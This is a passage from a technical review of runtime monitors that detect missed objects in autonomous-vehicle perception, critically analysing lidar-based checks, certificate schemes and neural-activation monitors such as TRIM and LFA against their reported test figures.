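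Buerkle and colleagues report a false-alarm rate below 2%, which is the share of the monitor's detections that matched no labelled object (59 of 3,101). Readers can't calculate the share of error-free frames with an alarm, because the paper doesn't give the number of frames. If there were 1,000 frames, 59 false alarms would mean one in every 17 frames. Many of the false alarms came from roadside bushes, low branches and errors in the map of the road's edge, and one came from spray behind a car on a wet road.

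The paper also doesn't report the monitor's recall on the objects the detector missed, and the counts aren't enough to calculate it with certainty. At a threshold of 0.5, PointPillars missed 90 objects and the combined system missed 4. If those 4 were among the 90, the monitor caught 86 of them, or 96%. Buerkle and colleagues write that it caught everything PointPillars missed. For that to be true, PointPillars must have detected the 4 objects and the monitor must have removed them. This is possible, because the monitor also removes detected objects that have no lidar points to support them, which is how it reduced the false alarms from 224 to 179 at a threshold of 0.1. But the 4 objects were hard to see in the lidar data, so PointPillars and the monitor more likely both missed them.

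On that reading, the monitor's recall falls as the detector improves. At a threshold of 0.1, PointPillars missed only 18 objects, and the monitor caught 14 of them, or 78%. Both systems missed the other 4, whereas about 0.02 shared misses would be expected if they failed independently. The overlap is perhaps unsurprising, since both relied mainly on the same lidar.

### Were the last four misses harmless?

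All four missed objects were vehicles, and Buerkle and colleagues discount them because the monitor had found a nearer vehicle in front of each.

This is mostly convincing, because the car can't reach a hidden vehicle without first reaching the one in front of it, but it doesn't hold when the vehicle in front moves away. Suppose a car at 50 km/h is 10 m behind a 5 m long van, and the van swerves around a vehicle that has stopped 5 m ahead of it. The car has 20 m to stop but needs about 23 m. The lidar would detect the stopped vehicle as soon as it came into view, but a system that had briefly detected it earlier could have already slowed the car down.

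The same exemption should apply to the detector. Buerkle and colleagues report that at thresholds of 0.3 or lower, most of the objects PointPillars missed were also hidden. At 0.3 it missed 34 objects, so fewer than 17 were in plain view. The monitor's real value is in catching that smaller group, which included a clearly visible cyclist. It is also useful at higher thresholds, since raising the threshold by just 0.1 made PointPillars miss a lorry directly ahead.

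Even if the four objects are excluded, the sample is small. The monitor found all 3,042 remaining objects, but by the rule of three its miss rate could still be about 1 in 1,000. If the four are included, the limit is about 1 in 330. There is much less evidence on how often the monitor catches objects that the detector missed. Without the four, it caught all 86 such objects at a threshold of 0.5, so it could still overlook up to 3.4% of objects of this kind. At a threshold of 0.2 there were only 16, and the limit is 17%. These figures also treat the objects as independent, although the same parked car could appear in several frames.

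### New streets, longer distances and missing returns

The validation and training frames came from the same drives, so PointPillars and the monitor's lidar network may have been tested on parked cars that were also in their training data, recorded moments earlier. On unfamiliar streets, PointPillars would probably miss more objects and the lidar network would probably help less. The slope rule should be less affected because it involves no training. But Buerkle and colleagues chose its 5° limit and the thresholds because they worked well in their experiments, and a steep street or a rough track could require different values.

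The 36 m zone also leaves out distant objects, which are harder to detect. An object at 72 m receives about a quarter as many lidar points as it would at 36 m, because the beams spread both sideways and vertically.

Buerkle and colleagues also assumed that every visible object returns lidar points. They checked this against the Lyft labels and found that more than 99.8% of the relevant objects contained more than two points, and that those with none were completely hidden. This is fair evidence about the labelled objects. But people usually draw three-dimensional labels around lidar points, so an object that returned none may never have been labelled. Neither the check nor the test would then include it, so a failure to detect it would not be counted as a miss.

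Much of the difficulty lies in sorting the points, as the group's earlier monitors show. The first, from 2020, used a dynamic occupancy grid, which tracks how occupied cells move and needs a lot of computing power. In 2021, Buerkle and colleagues replaced it with a simpler static grid and a motion check. The motion check predicts where a listed object should be a moment later and reports impossible jumps, turns or accelerations, so it can't detect an object that was never on the list. They tested the design in the CARLA simulator by adding position and speed errors to a perfect object list, but they didn't remove any objects from it. They also assumed that the points from the road surface had already been removed. A year later they conceded that removing those points safely isn't straightforward in practice, and most of the 2022 monitor is designed to do this.

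The comparison between grid and list, which the 2022 monitor adopted, can also miss an object right beside a listed one. It treats the box around each listed object, plus a safety margin for measurement noise, as part of that object. If a child stands right beside a listed car, the child's lidar points can fall inside that margin, and the monitor detects no conflict.

### Obstacles that an algorithm is sure to detect

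Depth Clustering is an existing lidar algorithm that doesn't use machine learning. It goes up each column of lidar points and marks the start of an obstacle where the slope changes by more than a set angle. This slope rule is simple enough to analyse mathematically, and *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) does so with the angle set to 10°.

If the lidar sits at height H and a beam points downwards at angle ξ, the beam strikes a vertical surface at distance D at a height of

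h = H − D tan ξ.

Suppose the sensor's height H is 2.184 m, as on the cars in the test data, and three neighbouring beams point down at 6.3°, 6.0° and 5.7°. The 6.3° beam hits the road just short of 20 m. The other two would hit an upright object at 20 m at heights of 8 cm and 19 cm. If the object is taller than 19 cm, both beams hit it, and the line between the two points is vertical, so the algorithm is certain to mark the object. If the object is 10 cm tall, only one beam hits it, but the slope from the last road point up to that point is about 21°, which is still steep enough for the algorithm to mark the object.

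The algorithm misses the 10 cm object when it is half a metre farther away. The 6.0° beam then strikes it only 3 cm above the ground and 72 cm beyond the last road point. The slope between these two points is about 2°, so the algorithm treats the object as road. At this distance, an object must be about 14 cm tall to be certain to be detected.

The minimum height therefore jumps up and down with distance, so Bansal and colleagues draw a straight line above the peaks to get a usable limit. For the main lidar in the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of the robotaxi company's recordings, the minimum height stays below 0.5 m for distances up to 75 m. Bansal and colleagues also extend the result to tilted surfaces, objects raised off the ground, changes in the road's slope and noise in the measured distances.

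The guarantee holds only if every beam that meets a solid surface returns strongly enough to register, which excludes fog, smoke, dust, rain and surfaces that absorb or deflect the light. The object must also be wide enough to catch a beam, which means about 18 cm at 75 m. At least one beam must hit the road in front of the object, and the nearest such beam lands 6.7 m from the lidar, so the guarantee doesn't cover anything closer. The guarantee also applies only to the step that separates obstacles from road. Later steps in Depth Clustering group points and filter out noise, and the proof doesn't rule out that one of these discards a real obstacle.

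Bansal and colleagues then ran the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo. Of 98,224 labelled objects, 93,030 were far enough away for the guarantee to apply, and 7,565 of these could have collided with the car. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 as detected and 163 as possible misses. The researchers inspected the 163 by hand and decided that none was a real miss. In 153 cases they judged the labelled box to be too large or in the wrong place, and in the other 10 the algorithm had split one vehicle into two boxes.

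These decisions seem reasonable. In one example, the detection covered 73.5% of an oversized label when the pass mark was 75%. But the researchers knew which answer would support their claim, and they didn't inspect the 7,402 successes in the same way, so any label errors they found could only improve the result. The evaluation also left out false alarms. The labelled objects were mostly vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, nearly all far taller than the 0.5 m limit, so the test included few of the low objects for which the derivation matters most.

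### From a detection distance to a speed limit

In Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, the same algorithm becomes a monitor that can brake. If Depth Clustering finds an obstacle that the main detector's list doesn't cover, and the car could hit it, the car makes an emergency stop. The guaranteed detection distance also determines a safe speed:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

Here a is the deceleration, L the delay and D the distance at which detection is certain, minus a small margin. Bansal and colleagues get a speed of 17.71 m/s (64 km/h) for the lidar in their simulator and an obstacle 0.75 m tall (the rear of a saloon car), which corresponds to a detection distance of about 21 m.

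The guarantee's speed limit assumes that the car brakes at 7.5 m/s² after a delay of only 0.01 s. With a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s², the same detection distance allows about 47 km/h. The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away from the car, so it excludes a pedestrian who steps into the road. When Bansal and colleagues deleted a stationary car from the detector's list in simulation, runs below the speed limit ended no worse than runs in which the car braked from the start.

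A separate lidar can cover the blind area close to the car. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental vehicle with a lidar mounted low on its front and connected to a small computer that can apply the brakes. The computer receives the planned path, calculates the strip of road that the car's body will sweep, and checks that strip for lidar points without using the main system's object list.

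They simulated a cylinder 0.6 m tall at the outer edge of the car's path, on straight roads and on bends with radii down to 6 m, at speeds up to 30 km/h:

| Area that the monitor checks | Runs in which it missed the cylinder | Collisions despite a braking command |
|---|---|---|
| Parallelogram ahead of the car | 0% | 36.1% |
| Strip traced by the rear corners | 57.7% | 1.0% |
| Full path of the car's body | 0% | 0% |

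With the parallelogram, the system always detected the cylinder eventually, but often too late for the car to stop. With the narrow strip, the cylinder could stay outside the checked area for the whole approach. A monitor can therefore overlook an object that is in its data because it checks the wrong part of the road. Recent experiments of this kind seem scarce, and this one used simulated lidar data and a single shape. The system also discards objects below a minimum size, a limit that the experiment didn't test with its 0.6 m cylinder.

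### Requiring evidence that the road is clear

All of these monitors search the sensor data themselves. *Certified Control* (2021) proposes that the main system search the data instead and give the monitor a certificate, which contains evidence that the system's planned action is safe. The monitor only checks the certificate, so it can be small enough to verify formally.

For lidar data, Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues, in *Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars*, describe five checks. The certificate sorts lidar points into objects and ground, and each point can carry a digital signature so that the main system can't invent it. The monitor checks that

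- the points of each object lie close together,
- they move at compatible speeds,
- every cell of a grid over the view ahead contains at least one point,
- every point labelled as ground lies at ground height,
- no object lies within the car's stopping distance.

A main system that has missed a pedestrian would probably fail the monitor's check. If it leaves out the pedestrian's points, some cells will be empty. If it labels them as ground, the monitor can detect the error from their height. If it includes them as an object, the monitor compares their distance with the stopping distance. The monitor could still miss an object smaller than a cell, because the main system could fill that cell with a point from the background.

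An occupancy grid marks an obstacle only where there are lidar points, so missing data look like free road. A certificate has to contain a point for every cell, so missing data should lead to an alarm. This is safer in principle, but a wet road that reflects the beams away could then stop the car. However, the certificate represents open sky and anything out of range as points at infinite distance. If the lidar also reports an absorbed beam this way, a matt black car could look like open sky, and none of the five checks would detect the error.

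The evidence so far comes from four scenes in CARLA. One recreates the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle. The monitor flagged the bicycle as too close and would have braked. But the main system had correctly separated the bicycle from its surroundings, so the scene tested the stopping-distance check and not the response to a missed object. Guajardo and colleagues say that their checks don't yet allow for sensor noise or missing points.

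### Comparing object lists within and between vehicles

Engineers can also compare the lists of objects that two complete detectors produce. In *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024) do this with a camera detector and a lidar detector. They calculate a zone from the car's speed, steering and braking ability, and require at least two kinds of sensor data to support every object inside it. They tested the method on a model car in a laboratory and assessed it qualitatively, so their results provide little evidence about recall on real roads. The method also can't reveal a pedestrian whom both detectors miss.

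Another vehicle may have a better view. *Connected Vehicle Perception Monitoring* (Castelino, Rothemann and colleagues, 2024) proposed that cars and roadside sensors share their object lists by radio, using existing European message standards. A monitor would combine the lists and check each car's list against the combined one. Pedestrians and cyclists could also send their positions from a phone. This is the only approach here that could reveal a child hidden behind a parked van, because a sensor across the street might see the child.

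Castelino and colleagues present a concept and a plan for testing it in simulation, not measured results. The monitor would have to match entries in different lists that refer to the same object, even though each vehicle's estimate of its own position is slightly off. Messages also take time to arrive, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 4 m in 0.3 s. Running the monitor on a roadside computer would keep it independent of the car's own computer, but they note that it might then be too slow. The method also needs another equipped vehicle or sensor with a view of the same spot, which is unlikely on a country road at night.

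### Objects that leave nothing to compare

The clearest weakness of the lidar methods is that they miss low debris. A plank or a flattened tyre may return plenty of points, but they lie so close to the road that a slope rule deletes them. Making the rule more sensitive causes false alarms from the road surface, as the jump from 41 to 539 in the Intel test suggests. A camera network could recognise the plank from its colour and texture, but in the Intel design it cannot restore a point that the slope rule has scored at 0.5 or less.

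The lidar may record no points from dark or mirror-like surfaces. A camera or radar might still detect the object, so Buerkle and colleagues recommend adding other types of sensor. In their test, PointPillars and the monitor used the same lidar, so a failure of that sensor would have affected both. The camera network could not have compensated, because it could only judge points that the lidar had recorded.

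Spray and fog can cause both false alarms and missed objects. Droplets can return a beam early, which creates a false obstacle and keeps the beam from reaching a pedestrian behind the droplets. Buerkle and colleagues consider false alarms from spray fairly harmless, because they usually make the car keep a longer distance from the vehicle ahead. They also suggest filtering spray out. Such a filter would have to determine whether a thin cloud of points is only water or includes a few points from a cyclist.

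## Experiments with monitors that read the detector's own signals

A lidar monitor can't find an object that returns no points, but a camera detector that fails to report the same object may still have responded to it in one of its layers. Introspection monitors try to use such responses. They need no extra sensor and little computing power, so they would be cheap to add to an existing car. How well they can work depends on how much evidence of a missed object remains in the network.

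### Where a detector loses an object

In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) tested two camera detectors on 36,335 labelled objects from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. For each missed object, they looked for the step in the network at which the detector lost it.

| What went wrong | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| No candidate box matched the object | 20.0% | 5.9% |
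| The detector moved a good box off the object | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| The detector classified the object as background | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| The detector chose the wrong class | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| A badly placed box with a higher score replaced a good one | 7.1% | 6.6% |

When Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet missed an object in these photographs, they had usually drawn a candidate box around it but scored every object class below 0.3 and treated the box as background. Faster R-CNN drew no candidate box for one in five of the objects it missed, and RetinaNet drew none for about one in 17, so a monitor had no low score to detect in those cases.

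A monitor can't easily use those boxes, because RetinaNet considers 163,206 candidates in an image of 640 by 480 pixels and nearly all of them do show background. Faster R-CNN first selects 1,000 regions that seem likely to contain some kind of object. Miller and colleagues suggest that a region rated highly at this stage but with no object in the final list could indicate a miss. They didn't test the idea, and with so many regions per image, false alarms could be a serious problem.

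The proportions also depend on the setting. In images from robots exploring underground, the detectors classified 83 to 95% of the missed objects as background. When a robot saw household objects from unusual angles, the detectors mostly confused them with other classes.

### Confidence scores as an alarm

The simplest introspection monitor raises an alarm when the detector's scores are low. Yatbaz and colleagues tested one as a baseline for TRIM. It used the highest score in each frame, so one clearly visible lorry could prevent an alarm even if the detector missed another road user. Its AUROC for recognising frames with a missed road user was 0.436, which is worse than guessing, and averaging over four frames lowered it to 0.423. They write that this is probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects, which raises the highest score.

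The highest score is a crude measure, and the average score is also unreliable. In *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment* (2021), Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub used the mean of all scores above 0.5 to predict frames with poor detection. With two versions of a detector, the AUROC was 0.653 and 0.665 on the larger and more varied BDD100K driving dataset, but 0.320 and 0.358 on KITTI, where 0.5 is chance level. A low average therefore tended to indicate poor detection on BDD100K but better detection on KITTI, so engineers couldn't know in advance how to interpret it on a new road.

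A fixed rule that low confidence means danger doesn't extract the information about misses in the detector's confidence scores, but a trained network can extract some of it. *LFA* includes a monitor that learns from these scores, and its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.85. On BDD100K, it ranked frames slightly better than a monitor trained on the activations of the detector's last layer.

### Searching for individual missed objects

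*Failing to Learn* (Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) compared a detector's results on pairs of similar images. If the detector finds a car in one frame but not in the next, or in the right image of a stereo camera but not in the left, it has probably missed the car in the other image. A tracker or a depth map shows where the missing box should be. A small classifier then uses the box's position, size, score and overlap with other boxes to predict whether the inconsistency is a real miss.

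The whole system was trained on images from a video game and tested on KITTI. Its average precision was 0.94 with the best of three detectors. (Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and average precision combines it across all levels of recall.) Treating every inconsistency between frames as a miss gave 0.87. Comparing frames flagged 1,335 misses and comparing the stereo images flagged 1,509, but both checks flagged only 493 of the same misses, so they complement each other. But a car that the detector finds in neither image causes no inconsistency, and it doesn't lower the 0.94 because that score covers only the inconsistencies.

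*Did You Miss the Sign?* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2019) describes a monitor that uses a camera detector's activations to find traffic signs the detector missed. Each layer of the detector produces a stack of grids, called channels, and each cell in a grid holds an activation value for a patch of the image. In the study, missed signs had usually still caused strong activations at their positions. The monitor therefore finds areas of strong activation where the detector reported no sign. For each area, it records the highest value in each of 4,640 channels and uses these values to classify the area as a missed sign or a harmless pattern.

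At 80% recall, 90% of the alarms were right on Belgian test images and 91% on German ones, although neither the detector nor the monitor had trained on German images. With a classifier that examined the boxes the detector had rejected, only 49% of the alarms were right on the Belgian images at the same recall. But here too the recall leaves out the hardest cases, because it doesn't count signs that caused no strong activation.

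In *Introspective False Negative Prediction for Black-Box Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (2021), researchers at Tongji University in Shanghai trained a monitor to predict a box around each car the detector missed. The monitor is a separate network that learns from camera images and a list of the cars missed in them, so strictly speaking it doesn't read the detector's own signals. The researchers wanted to avoid hand-written rules because more than 28% of the misses involved none of the factors usually blamed, such as the object being partly hidden.

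On KITTI, the monitor caught 1,703 of the cars that the detector missed (88.10%) and overlooked about 230. It also raised about 375 false alarms, so its precision was 81.95%.

These figures come from a test that favoured the monitor. The monitor had been trained on KITTI, whereas the detector had been trained on general photographs instead. The monitor may therefore have worked mainly as a better-adapted car detector, and a detector trained on KITTI would have left misses that were harder to find. Every test image also contained at least one missed car. Images without misses could only have added false alarms, so precision would probably be lower in ordinary driving.

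### Judging the whole frame

In *Per-frame mAP Prediction*, Rahman and colleagues trained a monitor to predict when a frame's mean average precision falls below a limit, rather than to locate errors. Misses, false detections and badly placed boxes can all lower that precision. The monitor received the mean, maximum and standard deviation of every channel in the detector's last layer. When the training and test images came from the same collection, its AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.90. When the detector and monitor were trained on KITTI and tested on BDD100K, the monitor still had AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.86, but training on BDD100K and testing on KITTI gave only 0.59 and 0.70.

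The same experiments give a reason to question what such monitors learn, because on KITTI a simple count of the detector's confident boxes would have done about as well as the trained monitor. Rahman and colleagues suspected that detectors do worse in crowded scenes, so they tested a high count as a warning signal. On KITTI its AUROC was only 0.128 and 0.110. Reversing a signal turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a, so an alarm for frames with few boxes would have scored 0.872 and 0.890, compared with 0.902 and 0.846 for the trained monitor. On BDD100K, the reversed count would have done much worse than the trained monitor.

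Averaging over a frame also hides small objects. Suppose a channel has 16,384 cells and a missed pedestrian raises the activation in four of them by 1. The channel's mean rises by about 0.0002, and its maximum may not change if a lorry elsewhere causes a stronger activation. A monitor that receives only these means and maxima probably learns to recognise difficult scenes more than to detect the pedestrian.

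In *Introspection of 2D Object Detection Using Processed Neural Activation Patterns*, Yatbaz et al. at the University of Warwick and Queen's University Belfast developed this approach further by removing weak activations before training a monitor for camera detectors. On BDD100K, this reduced the share of errors that the monitor missed by 14% and improved its overall performance by 3%.

The step made no difference for lidar, because an empty road returns few points and far fewer than 1% of the activations are above zero already. Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues therefore tried activations from other layers in *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (2024). They used two lidar detectors, PointPillars and CenterPoint, on KITTI and nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives in several cities. They also had the monitor predict any missed object instead of low mean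 average precision. Earlier layers gave better warnings than the last one but required more computation. Their companion study, *Integrity Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (2024), used spatial filtering to focus the monitor on the areas that matter for safety.

### Letting the monitor weigh the layers

*LFA* (layer feature attention) monitors camera detectors. It averages each channel in four of the detector's layers and uses an attention mechanism to learn how much weight to give each layer. To train it, the researchers ran the finished detector on images that the detector hadn't trained on. A detector usually makes fewer errors on its own training images, so those would give the monitor too few typical misses to learn from.

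The tests compared *LFA* with a monitor based on confidence scores and two earlier designs by the Warwick group. This table gives the AUROC, with the share of error frames that each monitor missed in brackets:

| Detector and images | Confidence scores | Last layer | Last layer without weak activations | LFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, KITTI | 0.854 (18%) | 0.891 (6%) | 0.887 (6%) | 0.912 (21%) |
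| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0.735 (31%) | 0.793 (20%) | 0.772 (46%) | 0.842 (20%) |
| DETR, BDD100K | 0.798 (42%) | 0.774 (33%) | 0.770 (39%) | 0.805 (13%) |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 0.701 (17%) | 0.697 (4%) | 0.699 (7%) | 0.716 (3%) |

LFA has the highest AUROC in every row, but with DETR on KITTI it missed 21% of the error frames at the chosen threshold, while the two last-layer monitors missed 6% and the confidence-score monitor missed 18%. Removing weak activations, which had helped in the earlier study, slightly lowered the AUROC in three of the four rows. However, the earlier monitor predicted low mean average precision rather than misses, which this one predicts.

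The lowest share of missed errors, 3%, is less impressive than it looks. The F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) in that test was 0.805, which implies a precision of about 69%. If about 69% of the frames contained a detector miss, a monitor that raised an alarm in every frame would have the same precision and catch every error. *LFA* doesn't report the share of frames that contained a miss, or any false-alarm rates.

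The paper also shows two false alarms and links them to missing labels. The detector had found unlabelled distant vehicles in one example and an unlabelled bicycle in the other. But since it found these objects, nothing in either example justifies an alarm for a missed object.

### Five statistics and four frames

TRIM monitors the detector's signals over a short sequence of frames. Objects often disappear gradually, for instance as a parked van hides more and more of a cyclist, so a sequence may reveal more than a single frame does. Yatbaz and colleagues tested this with an unmodified CenterPoint detector.

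TRIM reads activations at up to three points in the detector, which have 128, 256 and 256 channels. For each channel, it calculates five statistics over the whole grid: the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum, and the 5th and 95th percentiles. All three points together give 3,200 numbers per frame, but the version that worked best uses only the two earlier points, which give 1,920. A small temporal network receives these numbers for the current frame and the previous three, a span of 1.5 seconds, and estimates the probability that the detector's current list of objects is missing a road user. This last step takes 0.159 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

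Yatbaz and colleagues trained the monitor on 560 nuScenes scenes of 20 seconds each, chose its settings on another 140 and tested it on 150 more. CenterPoint had probably trained on the first 700 of these scenes, so the monitor may have learned from misses that differ slightly from those on new scenes. The effect may be small, since the share of frames containing a miss was similar in the training set (13.5%) and the test set (15.3%).

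The monitor's AUROC was 0.686 with one frame and 0.704 with four. At 95% recall, its false-alarm rate fell from 0.818 to 0.759. A much simpler method, which measures how far a frame's statistics are from those of error-free training frames, reached an AUROC of 0.617.

The gain from memory is small, at 0.018. Yatbaz and colleagues trained each version three times and the results hardly varied, which rules out luck in the training but doesn't show how much the gain depends on the choice of scenes. The same monitor scored 0.736 on the 140 validation scenes, which differs from its test score by 0.032, more than the gain from memory. Still, both versions were tested on the same scenes, and memory also helped when the monitor used all three points, so the improvement is probably real.

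A version of TRIM that predicts misses half a second ahead did about as well as the version for the current frame, with an AUROC of 0.697 against 0.692. This doesn't necessarily show that TRIM can give early warning. A miss often lasts for several frames, so a monitor that detects current misses would also seem to predict misses in later frames. Yatbaz and colleagues acknowledge that persistent errors may contribute to this result.

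### Alarms in four frames out of five

The test set contains 6,019 frames, of which 918 have a miss and 5,101 don't. From the reported rates, one can work out what the best version of TRIM would do at different thresholds:

| Recall | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Frames with a miss but no alarm | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.239 | 459 | 1,220 | 459 | 27% |
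| 80% | 0.502 | 734 | 2,560 | 184 | 22% |
| 90% | 0.642 | 826 | 3,270 | 92 | 20% |
| 95% | 0.759 | 872 | 3,870 | 46 | 18% |

At 95% recall, the monitor raises about 872 true alarms and about 3,870 false ones, and it raises no alarm in 46 frames where the detector missed an object. In total, it raises an alarm in 79% of all frames. The recordings cover 50 minutes at two frames a second, so the monitor raises more than one false alarm a second. Any fallback that slows the car would be active almost all the time.

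An alarm also adds little information, since it raises the chance that a frame contains a miss only from 15% to 18%. The absence of an alarm is more informative, because only 46 of the roughly 1,275 frames without one (3.6%) contain a miss. A car could perhaps use this as weak evidence that the list is complete, but frames without an alarm make up only a fifth of the driving.

At 99% recall, every version has a false-alarm rate between 0.919 and 0.946. The monitor misses only about nine of the 918 bad frames, but it also raises an alarm in at least 4,680 of the 5,101 good ones, so it is only slightly more useful than raising an alarm in every frame.

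Even these figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose each threshold using the test results. A company would have to set the threshold beforehand using other recordings, so recall on the road could be lower. Yatbaz and colleagues conclude that TRIM provides an additional signal with little computation but shouldn't serve as an alarm on its own, which seems right.

### What the label asks of the monitor

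TRIM's task is in some ways harder than the task a car requires. The label covers every annotated road user in the corridor, and the paper describes no exemption for hidden ones. People who label recordings can mark a car behind a lorry because they saw it a moment earlier. The lidar may return few or no points from that car, so the activations may contain no trace of it. Buerkle and colleagues discounted such vehicles when they evaluated the Intel monitor.

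Many visible misses in the corridor are harmless as well. A car at 50 km/h needs about 23 m to stop for a stationary object, less than half of the corridor's 50 m length. The corridor is 11 m wide, so it can include parked cars on both sides of a street. A lorry that CenterPoint lists as a bus also counts as a miss, although the planner would avoid it either way. If harmless misses are common, a monitor could be better at recognising dangerous ones than the AUROC of 0.704 suggests.

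It is unknown how much a stricter label would improve the monitor. Yatbaz and colleagues varied only the distance within which a detection must match an object. When they shortened that distance, the AUROC rose, but the false-alarm rate at 95% recall stayed roughly the same. The label is also too lenient in other ways. It leaves out anything beyond 50 m, as well as a cyclist approaching from more than 5.5 m to the side. It also accepts any detection that scores above 0.1, but a real system using that threshold would probably report too many objects that aren't there.

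Labeling only dangerous misses would also make true cases rarer. Suppose only 92 of the 6,019 frames contained a dangerous miss, and a much better monitor had a false-alarm rate of 20% at 95% recall. It would raise about 87 true alarms and 1,185 false ones, so only 7% of its alarms would be right, compared with 18% for TRIM.

### Why the results can't be ranked

Judged by the headline figures, the monitors seem to have become worse since 2017, but the figures measure different things.

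| Monitor | What it has to catch | What the score leaves out | Best reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramanagopal and colleagues | A car missed in one of two similar images | Cars missed in both | Average precision 0.94 |
| Rahman and colleagues, 2019 | A missed sign | Signs without strong activations | 91% precision at 80% recall |
| Rahman and colleagues, 2021 | A frame with low average precision | Single misses that barely lower the average | AUROC 0.90 |
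| Tongji University, 2021 | A missed car | Images without misses | 82% precision at 88% recall |
| *LFA* | A frame with a missed vehicle or person | Other kinds of object | AUROC 0.91 |
| TRIM | A frame with a missed road user in the corridor | Road users outside the corridor | AUROC 0.70 |

Precision depends heavily on how common misses are in the test. At 80% recall, 22% of TRIM's alarms are correct. If half of the frames contained a miss, 61% of the alarms from the same monitor at the same threshold would be correct. The researchers at Tongji University say they couldn't compare their accuracy with earlier work, because earlier monitors first select suspicious places, and the accuracy reported for them measures how well they classify those places.

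AUROC depends on how hard misses are to recognise, but not on how common they are. In the *LFA* tests, the monitor based on the last layer scored 0.891 with DETR and 0.793 with Faster R-CNN on the same KITTI images. Changing the detector therefore shifted the score by about 0.10, at least twice LFA's largest improvement over that monitor. Switching to a lidar detector on nuScenes, with another definition of a miss, could easily shift the score by more.

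Comparisons within a paper are more reliable than comparisons between papers, because the monitors are tested on the same detector, images and labels. They show modest gains. LFA's AUROC is 0.02 to 0.05 higher than that of the last layer alone, and adding memory to TRIM raises its AUROC by about 0.02.

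## Experiments in bad weather, at night and with unknown objects

Researchers tested most of the monitors described so far on recordings similar to those used to build them. TRIM's training and test scenes, for example, came from the same collection. Bad weather, darkness and unknown objects can change both how many objects the detector misses and how well a monitor detects those misses.

### Five detectors and a stop sign

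Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), drove a car towards a stop sign at 30 miles an hour in the CARLA simulator for *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*. They tested five camera detectors, all trained on COCO photographs: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, two versions of DETR, and RT-DETR. They used three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction, and four degrees of obstruction, which makes 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. Another 1,056 scenarios were harsher.

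They averaged the five detectors' scores for the sign, counting any score below 0.2 as zero. The car needs about 25.5 m to stop on a dry road, so the average had to reach 0.75 before that point. In clear weather with an unobstructed sign it did so easily. Among the weather settings, fog and a low sun did the most damage. These are some of the bad cases:

| Scenario | Average score at 25.5 m | Distance at which the average reached 0.75 and stayed there |
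|---|---|---|
| Clear day, ambulance partly hiding the sign | about 0 | 13.5 m |
| Rainy night, same ambulance | about 0 | 12.5 m |
| Rainy day, same ambulance | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Night with cloud, rain and fog, same ambulance | about 0 | 11–12 m |
| Heavy rain, fog and low sun, tree partly hiding the sign | 0.70 | 8 m |
| Fog and low sun, sign with altered colours | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

In the four ambulance scenarios, the ambulance caused most of the delay, and bad weather added only a metre or two. But rain also lengthens the car's stopping distance. By the formula that Vassilev and colleagues use, a car at this speed needs about 51 m to stop on wet asphalt, yet they used the dry-road distance in every scenario. If a group of detectors first detected the sign confidently from 30 m away in the rain, it would pass their test, but the car would still run past the sign.

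The average can fall below 0.75 even when most of the detectors have found the sign. If three score it at 0.9 and two at 0, for example, the average is 0.54. The study therefore shows when the detectors become confident as a group, not what share of objects each one finds. It also covers only stop signs, and CARLA simplifies weather and leaves out the motion blur of a real camera.

Two runs with a real car are more relevant to monitors. In both, a person partly blocked the stop sign. At 10 miles an hour, the average score fell from 0.85 to 0.15 about 10 m from the sign and recovered by 7 m, and the detectors disagreed sharply during the drop. At 25 miles an hour, all five detectors gave the sign a score of about zero until the car was closer than its stopping distance of 19 m. A monitor that compares the detectors could have raised an alarm in the slow run, but in the fast run there was no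 disagreement for it to detect before that point. Vassilev and colleagues treat a low average with little disagreement as evidence that the detectors have failed together. This doesn't help on the road, because five good detectors produce the same numbers when there is no stop sign.

### Rare objects, weather and noise

*CODA* (2022) collects 1,500 real driving scenes with about four unusual objects in each, from more than 30 categories. Standard detectors trained on large driving datasets reached a mean average recall of at most 12.8%. (This is the share of objects found, averaged over looser and stricter rules for matching boxes, so it is lower than recall at an IoU of 0.5.) A detector designed to find objects outside its known classes was also unreliable. The researchers picked these scenes for their difficulty, so the figure isn't a miss rate for ordinary driving, and newer detectors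 may do better. But it does show that good results on cars and pedestrians are weak evidence that a detector will find a dog on the road.

The effect of weather is less uniform. The camera detector that Taylor and colleagues tested missed far more objects at night than its limit allowed. But in Zimmermann and colleagues' tests, YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in ordinary photographs and 66.1% of those in a set with rain, snow and fog, so a test set labelled "bad weather" isn't necessarily harder for a detector. Perhaps the people in the weather photographs appear larger or stand farther apart.

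Image changes that people barely notice can harm detection more than obvious ones, so how strange an image looks to a person is evidently a poor guide to how a detector will handle it. Hashemi and colleagues added barely visible random noise to street scenes and tested PolyYolo, a detector trained on the same collection. Even the weakest noise caused a large drop in the number of objects found, and at the stronger levels PolyYolo detected no object correctly.

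### How monitors measure unfamiliarity

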